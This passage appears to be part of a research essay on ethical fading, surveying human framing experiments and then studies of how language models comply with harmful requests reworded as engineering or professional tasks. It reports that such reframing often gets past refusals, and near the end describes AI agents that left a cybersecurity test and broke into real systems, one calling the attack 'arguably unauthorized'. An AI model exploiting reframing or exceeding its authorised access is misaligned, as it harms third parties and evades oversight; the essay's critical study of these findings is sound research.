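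This mixed answer is probably the fairest reading of the laboratory evidence, but it rests on a generous interpretation of pupil dilation. Pupils also widen with effort and with the prospect of money. The better-paid side stayed the same for many trials in a row, so some of the early glances may reflect a learned strategy. The phrase "on some level aware" is also broad, since a body can respond to something the person doesn't consciously recognise, as in Gur and Sackheim's voice experiment.

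Eye tracking also records only attention to a fact. A participant can see the Joker without seeing that it would be wrong to deny it, and a buyer can carefully read the sentence about locked exits and still treat them as a building detail. Cheating games also state their rule in the instructions, so a participant who misreports a card has just read what he was supposed to do. This should make people in these games unusually likely to notice the moral side, so the finding that they often do is weak evidence about a manager whose file contains no such rule.

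### An experiment that could decide

A proper test of fading would first assign the frame at random. Some participants would get the factory file as a purchasing problem, some as a choice about other people's safety, and some with neutral instructions. Everyone would read the same facts, including the sentence on the fire exits, and an eye tracker could confirm that they had read it. The choice would need real consequences, perhaps for a charity, since an experiment can't put workers at risk.

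Right after choosing, participants would write down everything that had gone through their minds. The instructions wouldn't mention ethics, and coders who didn't know which frame each participant had seen would look for mentions of the danger to the workers. An excuse would count as awareness, because someone who writes that every factory in the district locks its doors has noticed the locked doors. Another group would make the choice without expecting a writing task, to check that expecting one hadn't changed what people chose.

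The last step is to test whether the frame changes people's choices by changing their awareness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 people given neutral instructions mention the danger, but only 40 of 100 given the business frame do. In both groups, 20 per cent of those who mention the danger choose the dangerous factory, and 60 per cent of those who don't mention it. Then 32 people choose that factory under the neutral instructions (14 who mentioned the danger and 18 who didn't) and 44 under the business frame (8 and 36). The difference in awareness accounts for the whole gap of 12. If instead 70 people in each group mentioned the danger, and 44 still chose the dangerous factory under the business frame, the frame must have worked in some other way, such as by supplying excuses or changing what people thought the rules were.

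Even the first pattern would not show that awareness changes the choice, because the researchers would have randomly assigned only the frame. Conscientious people may both mention the danger and avoid the factory. The researchers would therefore also have to vary awareness, by explicitly telling half of each group that the choice raises a moral question. This should close most of the gap between the frames if the business frame hides that question, but leave much of it if people saw the question and excused themselves.

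The experiment would need about 255 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 32 and 44 per cent, and more to show that a gap had closed. Rees and colleagues' groups were much smaller.

No published study appears to have combined these parts, and Codreanu wrote in 2026 that the field still lacks a systematic framework for diagnosing ethical blindness. Rees and colleagues assigned the frames and gave everyone the same facts, but did not measure whether people noticed a moral issue. Dill and colleagues measured fading and observed real lies, but did not assign a frame. *Implicit Theories and Issue Characteristics as Determinants of Moral Awareness and Intentions* (2015) found some evidence that the type of violation affects people's intentions through their moral awareness. However, that effect came from the type of violation rather than a frame, and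 the study measured only what people said they intended to do.

Recent experiments have mostly tested reminders. Huynh and colleagues varied the reminder and observed cheating, but did not measure awareness in between. Baader, Egorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations*, found that just showing people questions to think about did not improve their decisions.

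## Distance, abstraction and absent victims

A buyer who reads that a factory locks its fire exits can picture someone pushing at the door. Many decisions that lead to deaths bring no such image to mind. Suppose a bus company spends $600,000 a year on monthly brake inspections, and a manager asks an analyst whether inspecting every three months would be enough. She calculates that the change would save $400,000 and add 0.1 expected deaths each year. That is about one more death every ten years, but her spreadsheet shows it as 0.1, alongside figures such as the price of diesel.

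She typed in the number herself, so nothing was hidden from her, but the problem hardly looks like a moral one. No particular passenger is in danger, the harm appears as a decimal, and a crash would come only after a manager's decision, a mechanic's new rota, a worn brake pad and perhaps a wet road. Business problems often take this form, so some of the effect that researchers attribute to business frames may come from the lack of a visible victim.

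### Moral intensity

In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that moral issues differ in "moral intensity". The more intense an issue is, the more likely people are to recognise it as moral, and to judge, intend and act accordingly. He listed six features of moral intensity. Magnitude of consequences is the total harm, probability of effect is how likely the harm is, and temporal immediacy is how soon it will come. Proximity is how near the decision-maker feels to the victims. Concentration of effect is how much the harm falls on a few people instead of spreading over many. Social consensus is how widely people agree that the act is wrong.

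The extra exhaust from Volkswagen's 590,000 cars may have made many people ill. But each person's risk was tiny, any illness would come years later, the engineers would never meet the people affected, and no doctor could tell which patients the exhaust had made ill. A gas leak that put five of their colleagues in hospital would have done less harm, but the engineers would have felt much more strongly that it was a moral matter.

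Some of the features on Jones's list are good reasons to care more about a harm. A likely harm matters more than an unlikely one, and taking $1,000 from one person usually hurts more than taking $1 from each of a thousand. Proximity is not such a reason, because a stranger abroad suffers as much from bad air as a neighbour does. Overlooking a harm only because it is far away is a mistake, and this is the case where low moral intensity most resembles ethical fading. But the list doesn't settle whether people fail to notice remote victims or notice them and care less.

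### Moving the victim closer

The best-known evidence on proximity comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. An experimenter told each participant to shock a man every time he got an answer wrong, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results of 23 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. In four of them, with 40 participants each, Milgram changed how close the victim was to the participant. When the victim sat in another room and made no outcry, 26 participants went on to 450 volts. When they could hear him scream, 25 did. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when participants had to hold his hand to the shock plate.

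Two less famous versions fit the same pattern. When the participant only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When the victim was the participant's friend or relative, 3 of 20 did.

The drop from 25 to 12 is too large to put down to chance, but the last step, from 16 to 12, could be chance. Haslam and colleagues also pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and found that closeness still went with lower obedience when they held the other features constant. But the data have serious weaknesses. Milgram ran the versions at different times, and the ones on closeness used only men, as the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024). Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and if more of them doubted it in some versions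 than in others, the figures partly reflect that doubt.

Even at face value, these figures are poor evidence that distance hides the moral side. If participants carried on because they didn't realise they were hurting someone, hearing the screams should have stopped many of them, but it made almost no difference. Milgram described people who sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter but kept pressing the switches. They knew something was wrong, and having the victim in the room seems to have made it harder to act against that knowledge.

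Distance didn't give people a reason to hurt anyone, either. In one version, the victim was in the next room as usual but participants chose the voltage themselves, and only 1 of 40 went up to the maximum.

### A named child and a number

People can feel close to a stranger they will never meet if they know her name. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

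This identifiable-victim effect became one of the best-known findings in the psychology of giving, but later studies have found it to be weak or absent. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available studies in 2016, they found an average correlation of only about 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated parts of the 2007 research with 1,004 people and found no effect. They asked about hypothetical donations, though, and people giving real money may respond more to an identifiable victim.

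Slovic also studied compassion fade, the tendency to feel and give less as the number of people in need grows. People have given less to an appeal that showed two children than to one that showed a single child, so the decline can begin at two. Slovic argues that feeling depends on a vivid image, which people can form of one victim but not of many.

Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that compassion fell as the number of victims rose, but only when participants expected to be asked for money. When they told participants to let themselves feel their emotions, the decline disappeared. That looks like motivated fading, in which people expect that caring about so many victims will burden them and so suppress the feeling. It doesn't explain the case of the bus company's analyst very well, because nothing on her screen is likely to overwhelm her.

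Ezra Markowitz and colleagues found that committed environmentalists gave about as much to help eight pandas as to help one, while other people gave more to the single panda. People who already have a principle about wildlife may not need a particular animal to remind them of it.

Naming a victim might also affect how people judge wrongdoing. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that people judge the same unethical act more harshly when it has an identified victim. This result would fit Jones's theory, but it is weak evidence at present. Harvard's findings against Gino, which she disputes, concern four other papers, but that doesn't establish that the data in this one are sound. It is unclear who collected the data and whether the original files survive.

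Some of Gino's co-authors have tried to answer such questions about their own papers. In *Paper #132*, an entry on a website set up for this purpose, Pierce (2023) reports that Gino ran all three studies in a 2009 paper they wrote together, and that he no longer has the data from the first study. He says he has not seen enough evidence to suspect the paper.

### The opposite prediction

Construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s, suggests the opposite. Construal level is how abstractly a person represents a situation, and psychological distance is how remote it feels in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. According to the theory, people represent distant things more abstractly. Someone moving house next year thinks about a new start, but on the evening before the move she thinks about boxes and tape.

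Because moral principles are abstract and extenuating details are concrete, the theory predicts that people will give principles more weight, and details less, as distance increases. It therefore predicts that the analyst will more readily see that she is trading lives for money when the passengers are more remote.

*Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) reported four experiments that supported the idea that distance makes moral judgments stronger. In one, Israeli participants read about offences with extenuating details, such as a brother and sister who sleep together once and use contraception. They judged the acts more harshly when they imagined them happening next year than tomorrow. In another, people thought better of good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, when the deeds were further in the future.

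The result most relevant to fading concerns a woman who cuts up an old Israeli flag to clean her house. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* reports that when the act was set in the distant future, participants preferred to describe it as desecrating a national symbol rather than cutting a flag into rags. Distance seems to have made the moral description come more easily, but the researchers supplied both descriptions, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the moral one unprompted.

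Han Gong and Douglas Medin found the reverse in 2012. They changed how abstractly American students were thinking, rather than the distance. Some students wrote why they would look after their health, then why they wanted that, and so on through ever more general aims. Others wrote how they would do it, in ever more specific steps. In a supposedly unrelated task, the students who had answered "how" questions judged the flag, dog and incest stories more harshly. In a further experiment, students who had answered "how" questions also rated good deeds more favourably. Gong and Medin suggest that concrete thinking makes an act vivid, and they point to research on the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors described the defendants' deeds in very concrete words.

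Both teams gave their materials to Žeželj and Jokić in Belgrade, who set out to resolve the conflict in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). Whether an offence would happen the next day or the next year made no difference to how 116 students judged it, and adding the Israeli and American data, for 210 people in all, didn't change this. Distance in time also made no reliable difference to how 84 students rated good deeds. But 105 students judged offences more harshly through another person's eyes than through their own, with averages of 3.91 and 3.47 on a five-point scale, as the Israeli team had found. Another result matched Gong and Medin's, with 48 students judging more harshly after "how" questions than after "why" questions.

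The Israeli team offered an explanation for this last result in *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014). Someone in the habit of asking why may also ask why the offender did it, and find an excuse. That is plausible, but it means the theory can fit either outcome, since asking why can lead a person to a principle or to an excuse.

### Whether distance makes thinking abstract

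All of this assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested that assumption with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. Participants imagined everyday activities as near or remote and chose whether to describe each one by its purpose or its method. For example, they could describe making a list as getting organised or as writing things down.

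Distance in time raised abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. People who imagined the activities happening next year gave an average of about a third of an extra abstract answer out of 19. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and likelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance made answers less abstract, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding nicer. A study would need nearly 5,000 people to detect the effect of time reliably, but the typical earlier study had 70.

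A smaller project had a similar result. At SIPS (2025), a psychology conference in Budapest, researchers reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies of construal-level theory failed to replicate when repeated with 6,513 people in total.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a detailed reply to *Effects of Psychological Distance*, argues that many participants were inattentive, that some read the questions in a language that wasn't their own, and that some translations lost the original meaning. It also includes a reanalysis and a new experiment that do find an effect of time. The complaints about participants and translations are reasonable for a project on this scale. But participants rated next year as much more remote than tomorrow, so the original project seems to have changed how distant things felt, although the reply disputes whether those ratings tested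 the right thing.

Calderon and colleagues didn't ask about morality, so distance may still affect moral judgment. If it does, greater abstraction is an unlikely reason.

### A Monday two years away

Rees and colleagues used construal-level theory in the last of their experiments on business and ethical frames. They expected a business frame to keep people's minds on concrete, immediate goals, and abstract thinking to undo some of the frame's harmful effect. The 210 participants first did the same writing exercise as in the companion experiments, about either a business or an ethical decision. They then wrote a paragraph about what they might be doing next Monday, or on a Monday two years away, and played the dictator game with the imaginary $87.

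Under the business frame, people who had written about next Monday understated the pot by $18.75 on average, and those who had written about the distant Monday understated it by $7.77 (p = 0.02). Under the ethical frame, the averages were $12.05 and $14.69 respectively, and the difference was not reliable.

It would be surprising if writing a paragraph about the distant future removed more than half of the lying. The key test, of whether the exercise worked differently under the two frames, gave a p-value only just below 0.05. Among people who had thought two years ahead, the business group was more honest than the ethical group, an unpredicted result that may be chance. Rees and colleagues checked that participants remembered which Monday they had written about, but did not measure whether they were thinking more abstractly. The multi-laboratory result makes it doubtful that they were. Writing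 about a distant Monday may instead have distracted them from the game.

In the experiment with pictures of money and the Ten Commandments, Rees and colleagues measured abstraction by asking students how much they had thought about why they were making the allocation and about its most important aspects. Students in the ethical group scored higher, but the scores were only weakly linked to lying and didn't reliably account for the gap between the groups. Answers to the two questions also correlated at only 0.25, so the questions may not have measured the same thing. Rees and colleagues fairly describe their findings on abstraction as "mixed, and thus inconclusive".

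### Towards principles or away from victims

The analyst can make her problem more abstract by describing worn brake pads as risking people's lives to save money, which keeps the people in the description, or as 0.1, which leaves them out. Abstraction towards a principle might make the moral side easier to see, while abstraction away from the victims makes it harder. Milgram's results and those of the Israeli team could then both be right, because Milgram varied the distance to a victim, while the Israeli team's main offences, such as a family eating a dog that a car had already killed, had no obvious victim.

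Milgram's experiments fit this idea, at least for conduct. So does the panda study, in which people with a prior commitment didn't need to focus on a single animal in order to care. The experiment about Mondays fits loosely, since it changed the participants' own point of view but left the recipient as remote as before.

Gong and Medin's results fit this idea less well. Their students judged victimless offences more harshly after thinking concretely, although abstract thinkers had no victim to lose sight of. The idea can explain this only if concrete thinking also makes the act itself more vivid, as when someone pictures the dog on the plate. The Belgrade students were harsher when judging as another person would, even about a broken promise to a dying parent, which does have a victim. But this changed whose judgment they were giving and left the parent's distance the same.

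The claim about victims therefore has better support than the claim about principles, which rests mostly on construal-level theory. Both need a direct test. *Up Close & Personal* conjectures that people find it more acceptable to trade one harm against another when a dilemma is written abstractly, because it stirs less emotion, but its experiment varies all four kinds of distance at once. To separate the two kinds of abstraction, a researcher could write four versions of the brake memo. Two would give the harm as 0.1 expected deaths a year, and two would describe a passenger dying at some point in the next ten years. In each pair, one version would also mention the company's promise to put safety before cost. Readers would recommend an inspection schedule and then write down what they had considered. If the idea is right, the passenger and the promise should each make readers more likely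 to mention the danger, and the promise should have the larger effect when the memo gives only the number.

### The Pinto memo

Ford's analysis of fuel fires is the usual example of a calculation that hides its victims. It valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, about $49.5 million in all. A part to prevent the fires would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million vehicles, so by this analysis the part was not worth fitting. In the popular version, Ford used this sum to decide against fixing the Pinto's petrol tank and let its customers burn. Rees and colleagues repeat much of this version, including a description of the analysis as a "bloodless abstraction" that resulted in hundreds of avoidable deaths or severe burns.

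The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in 1991. Ford had prepared the document for the federal road-safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks across the American market, and the $200,000 figure came from the regulator. The document did not deal with rear-end collisions, which were the Pinto's problem, and Ford did not use it to design the Pinto's tank.

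This doesn't clear Ford. A California jury heard that the company's own crash tests had exposed the tank's weakness, and that better protection would have cost a few dollars a car. But the memo can't be evidence that a table of costs made the Pinto's designers overlook the people in the car. It is also a poor example of hidden victims. Anyone who sets a rule for 12.5 million vehicles has to work with numbers, because nobody can know in advance who will die. A table that left out the 180 deaths would have hidden far more, and readers found this one shocking because it listed the deaths and put a price on them.

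The Ford recall coordinator who voted against recalling the Pinto had photographs of a fatal fire in front of him as well as numbers. If the moral side of the decision faded for him, repetition explains this better than abstraction does.

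## What language models do when a harmful request is presented as another kind of task

People can't read the same case twice as if for the first time, so framing experiments have to compare different people. A chat model normally has no memory of earlier conversations, so a researcher can give the same model one request in several wordings, repeat each many times and compare the answers. This should make it much easier to measure how framing affects a model's refusals than to measure ethical fading in people. But in recent studies, researchers have tended either to change the request along with its description, or to keep the situation the same and ask the model for a moral opinion instead of help.

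### Naming the harm and helping with it

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five models that anyone can download and run: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1. He wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven areas of wrongdoing, with two versions of each scenario. In one, the user asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, as an auditor might. In the other, the user asked for help causing it. Each model answered each version three times, for a total of 4,200 answers.

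Gemma 3 also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how much it would help a wrongdoer, and Bugaud counted a score of 3 or more as compliance. The last column of the table below gives the share of cases in which a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and complied in the second.

| Area | Complied (3 or more) | Complied (4 or more) | Named the harm, then helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 4% |
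| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Abuses of workers | 49.7% | 5.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 79% |

Models helped with surveillance nearly six times as often as with trafficking, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Results for the areas in between depend more on the score at which an answer counts as help. Half of the answers about abuses of workers counted at a threshold of 3, but only about one in eighteen did at 4, so most of that help would have been only moderately useful. More than half of the surveillance answers still counted at 4.

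The area of wrongdoing affected compliance more than the choice of model did. Llama 3.3, the most cautious of the five models, complied with 16.0 per cent of requests on average, and Mistral Nemo complied with 57.4 per cent. Llama 3.3 gave no help in its 60 answers on environmental crime but helped with 51.7 per cent of the surveillance requests. Mistral Nemo helped with every surveillance request and 26.7 per cent of the trafficking requests. Bugaud calculated that the area of wrongdoing accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the scores and the model for 15 per cent. Differences between scenarios within an area accounted for another 26 per cent, so how often a model helps with one kind of labour abuse is a poor guide to how often it helps with another.

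Bugaud calls the cases in the last column "hypocrisy", and says that the models understand the harm and give guidance anyway. Armstrong's study of the drug company had much the same structure, with outside judges in one condition and directors in the other. In both studies, the researcher pointed to the moral issue only in the condition that produced the condemnation. A model that names the harm when a user tells it to look for one has the knowledge to recognise it, but showing whether it did so while designing the surveillance system would take evidence from its reasoning or internal workings.

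The two versions are also different requests. Explaining why a surveillance system threatens civil liberties is harmless, and a model that does this and then designs such a system for another user has refused neither request. The figures from 4 to 79 per cent therefore don't measure refusals that depend on framing.

### Separating the description from the subject

Bugaud's evidence about framing comes mostly from comparing the seven areas. After the experiment, he worked alone to sort the 140 requests for help into four overlapping categories by their wording. Nearly half the requests used engineering language. Requests in the two areas where models helped most relied heavily on this language, while those in the four strictest areas mostly named the harm in criminal-law terms. Bugaud concludes that presenting a harmful request as an engineering problem overrides the model's safety training.

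To show this, he would need four groups, but he has only two: surveillance requests described as engineering and trafficking requests described as a crime. He has no surveillance requests that name the harm plainly and no trafficking requests in engineering terms. If models would help with plainly worded surveillance requests about 85 per cent of the time, the subject explains the whole difference, and if they would help only 15 per cent of the time, the description does. His data fit both possibilities and anything in between.

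Bugaud's strongest example has the same problem. On labour abuse, models never helped to exploit migrants but helped with 84.4 per cent of the requests to monitor workers, which he attributes mainly to technical framing. He also notes that federal trafficking law covers the exploitation of migrants, while the monitoring of workers is unregulated. Even a careful model that was not swayed by technical language might treat a serious crime differently from something that many employers do legally. The rest of the surveillance results are harder to excuse, since the models also complied with 73.3 per cent of the requests about tracking dissent.

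Bugaud points out that the four strictest areas all have their own criminal laws and enforcement agencies, which scientific fraud and surveillance lack. He describes this in one passage as a pattern he noticed afterwards, and in another as one of the two criteria he used to choose the areas before collecting any data. Seven areas are too few to separate the effect of the law from the effects of wording, public notoriety, or how much safety training covered each subject (the last would be mismatched generalization). He lists five possible mechanisms but does not test them.

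He also cites 13 exploratory studies, with 14,650 further exchanges, in which models often helped with wrongdoing presented as ordinary professional work. Four of the rates he reports, on subjects such as discriminatory hiring and military escalation, are between 78 and 99.8 per cent. He gives no rate for the same requests in plain words, so it is unclear whether the professional framing made the models more likely to help.

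Every figure depends on grading by a language model. Llama 3.3 regraded 140 of the answers and agreed with Gemma 3 on whether the answer counted as help in 94.9 per cent of cases. But no person checked either judge, which Bugaud considers the study's most significant limitation. If models tend to overlook harm in technical language, a model acting as judge may overlook it too, and the true rate for surveillance would then be even higher than reported. A judge could also mark a vague answer as dangerous because its instructions specified which danger to look for.

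Each version of a scenario also had only one wording, so a clumsy or unusually persuasive phrase could have shifted a result. Bugaud ran compressed versions of the models, without the standing instructions that a company normally adds to a chat product, and either choice might change how often they refuse. He has not published the scenarios, for the good reason that they would amount to a list of requests that get past refusal, so nobody else can check how similar the requests in different areas are.

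An experiment to isolate the effect of framing would word each harmful request in both plain and technical language while asking for the same information. It would also need harmless requests in the same technical language. Otherwise, a model that had learned to refuse requests with engineering vocabulary would appear to succeed when it was only over-refusing. As a next step, Bugaud proposes removing each kind of wording from his requests in turn, which would do part of this.

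### The same requests to commercial products

Bugaud put the same scenarios to five commercial models through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, so the answers reflect the supplier's instructions and filters as well as the models. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 0.2 per cent of the harmful requests (one answer out of roughly 420), Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1.2, GPT-5.2 with 9.0 and GPT-4.1 with 12.6.

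Bugaud is generous in saying that these results follow the same pattern as those for the open models, only at a lower level. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest average compliance rates, at 16.4 and 9.4 per cent, but in the reverse order, and the two OpenAI models accounted for nearly all of that compliance. No model helped with corruption, election manipulation or trafficking. GPT-5.2 complied with 18.5 per cent of the requests about environmental crime and only 3.8 per cent of those about surveillance, the opposite of what the open models' results would suggest. Its figures are unreliable, though, because filters rejected so many requests that some rest on as few as four scenarios.

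Bugaud argues, probably correctly, that the bare models would comply more often than the products do, since the products add layers of refusal. But a programming assistant may turn down a request because it has nothing to do with programming. Bugaud also counted as refusals 22 requests that returned an empty reply on three attempts, though an empty reply may not be a refusal. The low compliance rates are a good sign for the products, but they are weaker evidence that the models inside them recognize a harmful request when it is described as another kind of task.

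He also says the gap between knowing and acting reappears, most sharply in Opus 4.7, which scored 16.7 per cent when asked to identify a harm and 0.2 per cent when asked to help with it. This is nearly the reverse of what he found in the open models, which named the harm and then helped. Opus 4.7 named it and refused, as its developer would want. It's also unclear what the 16.7 per cent measures, since a model asked only to identify a harm should succeed far more than one time in six.

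### When only the wording changes

Other researchers have kept a moral question fixed and changed only how they asked it. Their results bear on refusal indirectly, because they asked models for opinions rather than help, but the results do show how much a model's moral answers depend on the phrasing of the question.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether small changes in wording, such as adding a "not", alter a model's moral decisions. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether someone should steal to pay for medical care. They worded each decision in four ways, two of which contained a negation, and asked whether the model agreed. A model that agrees the person should steal ought to disagree that the person should not. Elkins and Chun converted every answer into a vote for or against the act. The score is the highest share of votes in favour under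 any wording minus the lowest, so a model whose support for the theft ranges from 20 to 90 per cent scores 0.70. Over 39,975 decisions, the average score was 0.52.

The small open-source models averaged 0.81, and the commercial models from both the United States and China averaged 0.36. Individual commercial models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20. Elkins and Chun attribute the difference to how much developers had invested in alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, because a model's size did not reliably predict its score. But they didn't measure that investment, and the open-source models were all small.

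The method also overstates inconsistency. Someone who thinks the theft would be permissible, but not a duty, can coherently disagree both that the person should steal and that the person should not, yet these answers get the worst possible score of 1. The small models disagreed with the positive statements 71 per cent of the time and with the negated ones 80 per cent of the time. A model would do this if it overlooked the "not" or tended to disagree with whatever it read. Elkins and Chun say that such a model in effect endorses robbery, but more likely it disapproves of robbery and has misread the sentence.

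Unrelated text can also change a model's answer to a moral question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories about pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In scenarios where one choice was clearly right, an unpleasant story lowered the small model Llama-3.2-3B's probability of making that choice by more than 30 percentage points on average.

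Much of that drop came from adding any story at all, since pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's score. Across the four models tested, the largest average gap between an unpleasant story and a neutral one was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model among them, did not reliably change its judgments of everyday actions or of long personal dilemmas. The 30-point shift was therefore found in one very small model, and it would be wrong to expect a similar shift from a leading model.

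Claims about what other people think are another kind of added text. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers when the claim was right, and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, so the models seemed unable to tell good moral advice from bad. But before seeing any claim, they had picked the moral answer that the benchmark counts as right only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. If their first answers were close to guesses, the models had little moral judgment for the claims to override.

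### Asking for a verdict or for advice

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the wording study that comes closest to comparing decision frames. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and had one model rewrite them in 11 ways. Four other models then judged who was at fault, making 129,156 judgments of the rewritten stories. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them.

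Trivial edits, such as a different location or an extra sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is within the range of about 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models judged the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a reader can discount a first-person account as one-sided and take a third-person account as neutral. The changes were also concentrated in close cases. Across all the rewritings, 54.0 per cent of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 8.9 per cent of verdicts that the other party was at fault.

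Changes to the task had larger effects than most changes to the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, 22.5 per cent of the verdicts on the original stories changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 per cent changed. When they gave the models only the story and inferred the verdicts from the replies, 55.0 per cent differed from the original verdicts.

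In a larger sample, the models blamed the narrator 38.2 per cent of the time when they had to give a verdict, and 9.2 per cent of the time when they got only the story. Without instructions to judge, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. This resembles the effect of a decision frame, since the model seems to treat the story as a request for support and its reply does not address blame. Another possible explanation is tact, since an adviser may notice that someone behaved badly and choose not to mention it. The comparison also depends on classifying free-form replies, and two human annotators chose the same one of five verdicts only 66.1 per cent of the time. They agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is probably real.

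Longer reasoning helps only sometimes. In Elkins and Chun's tests, reasoning improved Grok 4.1's score from 0.48 to 0.23, but other models improved less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models trained to reason at length before answering, and 19.4 per cent of their verdicts still changed with how the task was set.

These results make it plausible that a model's response to a harmful request would change with how the request is described, but they don't show how often this would happen. Thoughtful people disagree about most of the dilemmas tested, and a model that changes its answer about a quarrel between flatmates may still answer consistently about trafficking.

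### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have successors, whose developers publish their own safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests, while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports significant gains on the most relevant tests, which use conversations about self-harm and violence where the model has to infer a harmful purpose from the whole conversation, because typically no single message reveals it. It also found Astra better at recognising harm in requests to take actions, not just to write text. OpenAI ran the main tests without the product's other safeguards, so they are a better guide to the model itself than Bugaud's results from Copilot.

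OpenAI built its test of difficult requests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates the next model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 10 requests in 100, but on different ones. A test built from the older model's 10 failures would give the newer model a perfect score. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test don't represent ordinary use, and the same caution applies to the measured improvement between models.

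Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting work on it. This habit is promising for handling reframed requests. Its drawback appeared in tests of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding tool, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

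Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It also found that Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better when the system prompt included the safety instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat service. A business that builds on Mythos 5.1 without those instructions may get a less cautious model.

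Results like these describe how a model handles harmful requests overall, which can hide a weakness to one kind of framing. If 5 of 100 test requests present the harm as an engineering task, and a model helps with 3 of them but refuses the other 97 requests, it has still handled 97 per cent of the test safely. To find the weakness, a developer would have to report the rate for reframed requests alongside the rate for the same requests in plain words.

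OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. In its recorded reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed similar break-ins mainly to the models' belief that real systems were part of the exercise, but Anthropic later concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet.

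## The view that safety training did not reach the new wording

Developers train a model to understand language on trillions of words, and to refuse harmful requests on a far smaller set of examples. The model can then understand a harmful request whether it is written as a blunt question, a purchase order or a programmer's to-do list. But if the refusal examples were mostly blunt questions, it may have learned to refuse only those. On this view, a model helps with a reframed request because it never learned to refuse requests of that kind, not because it fails to see the harm.

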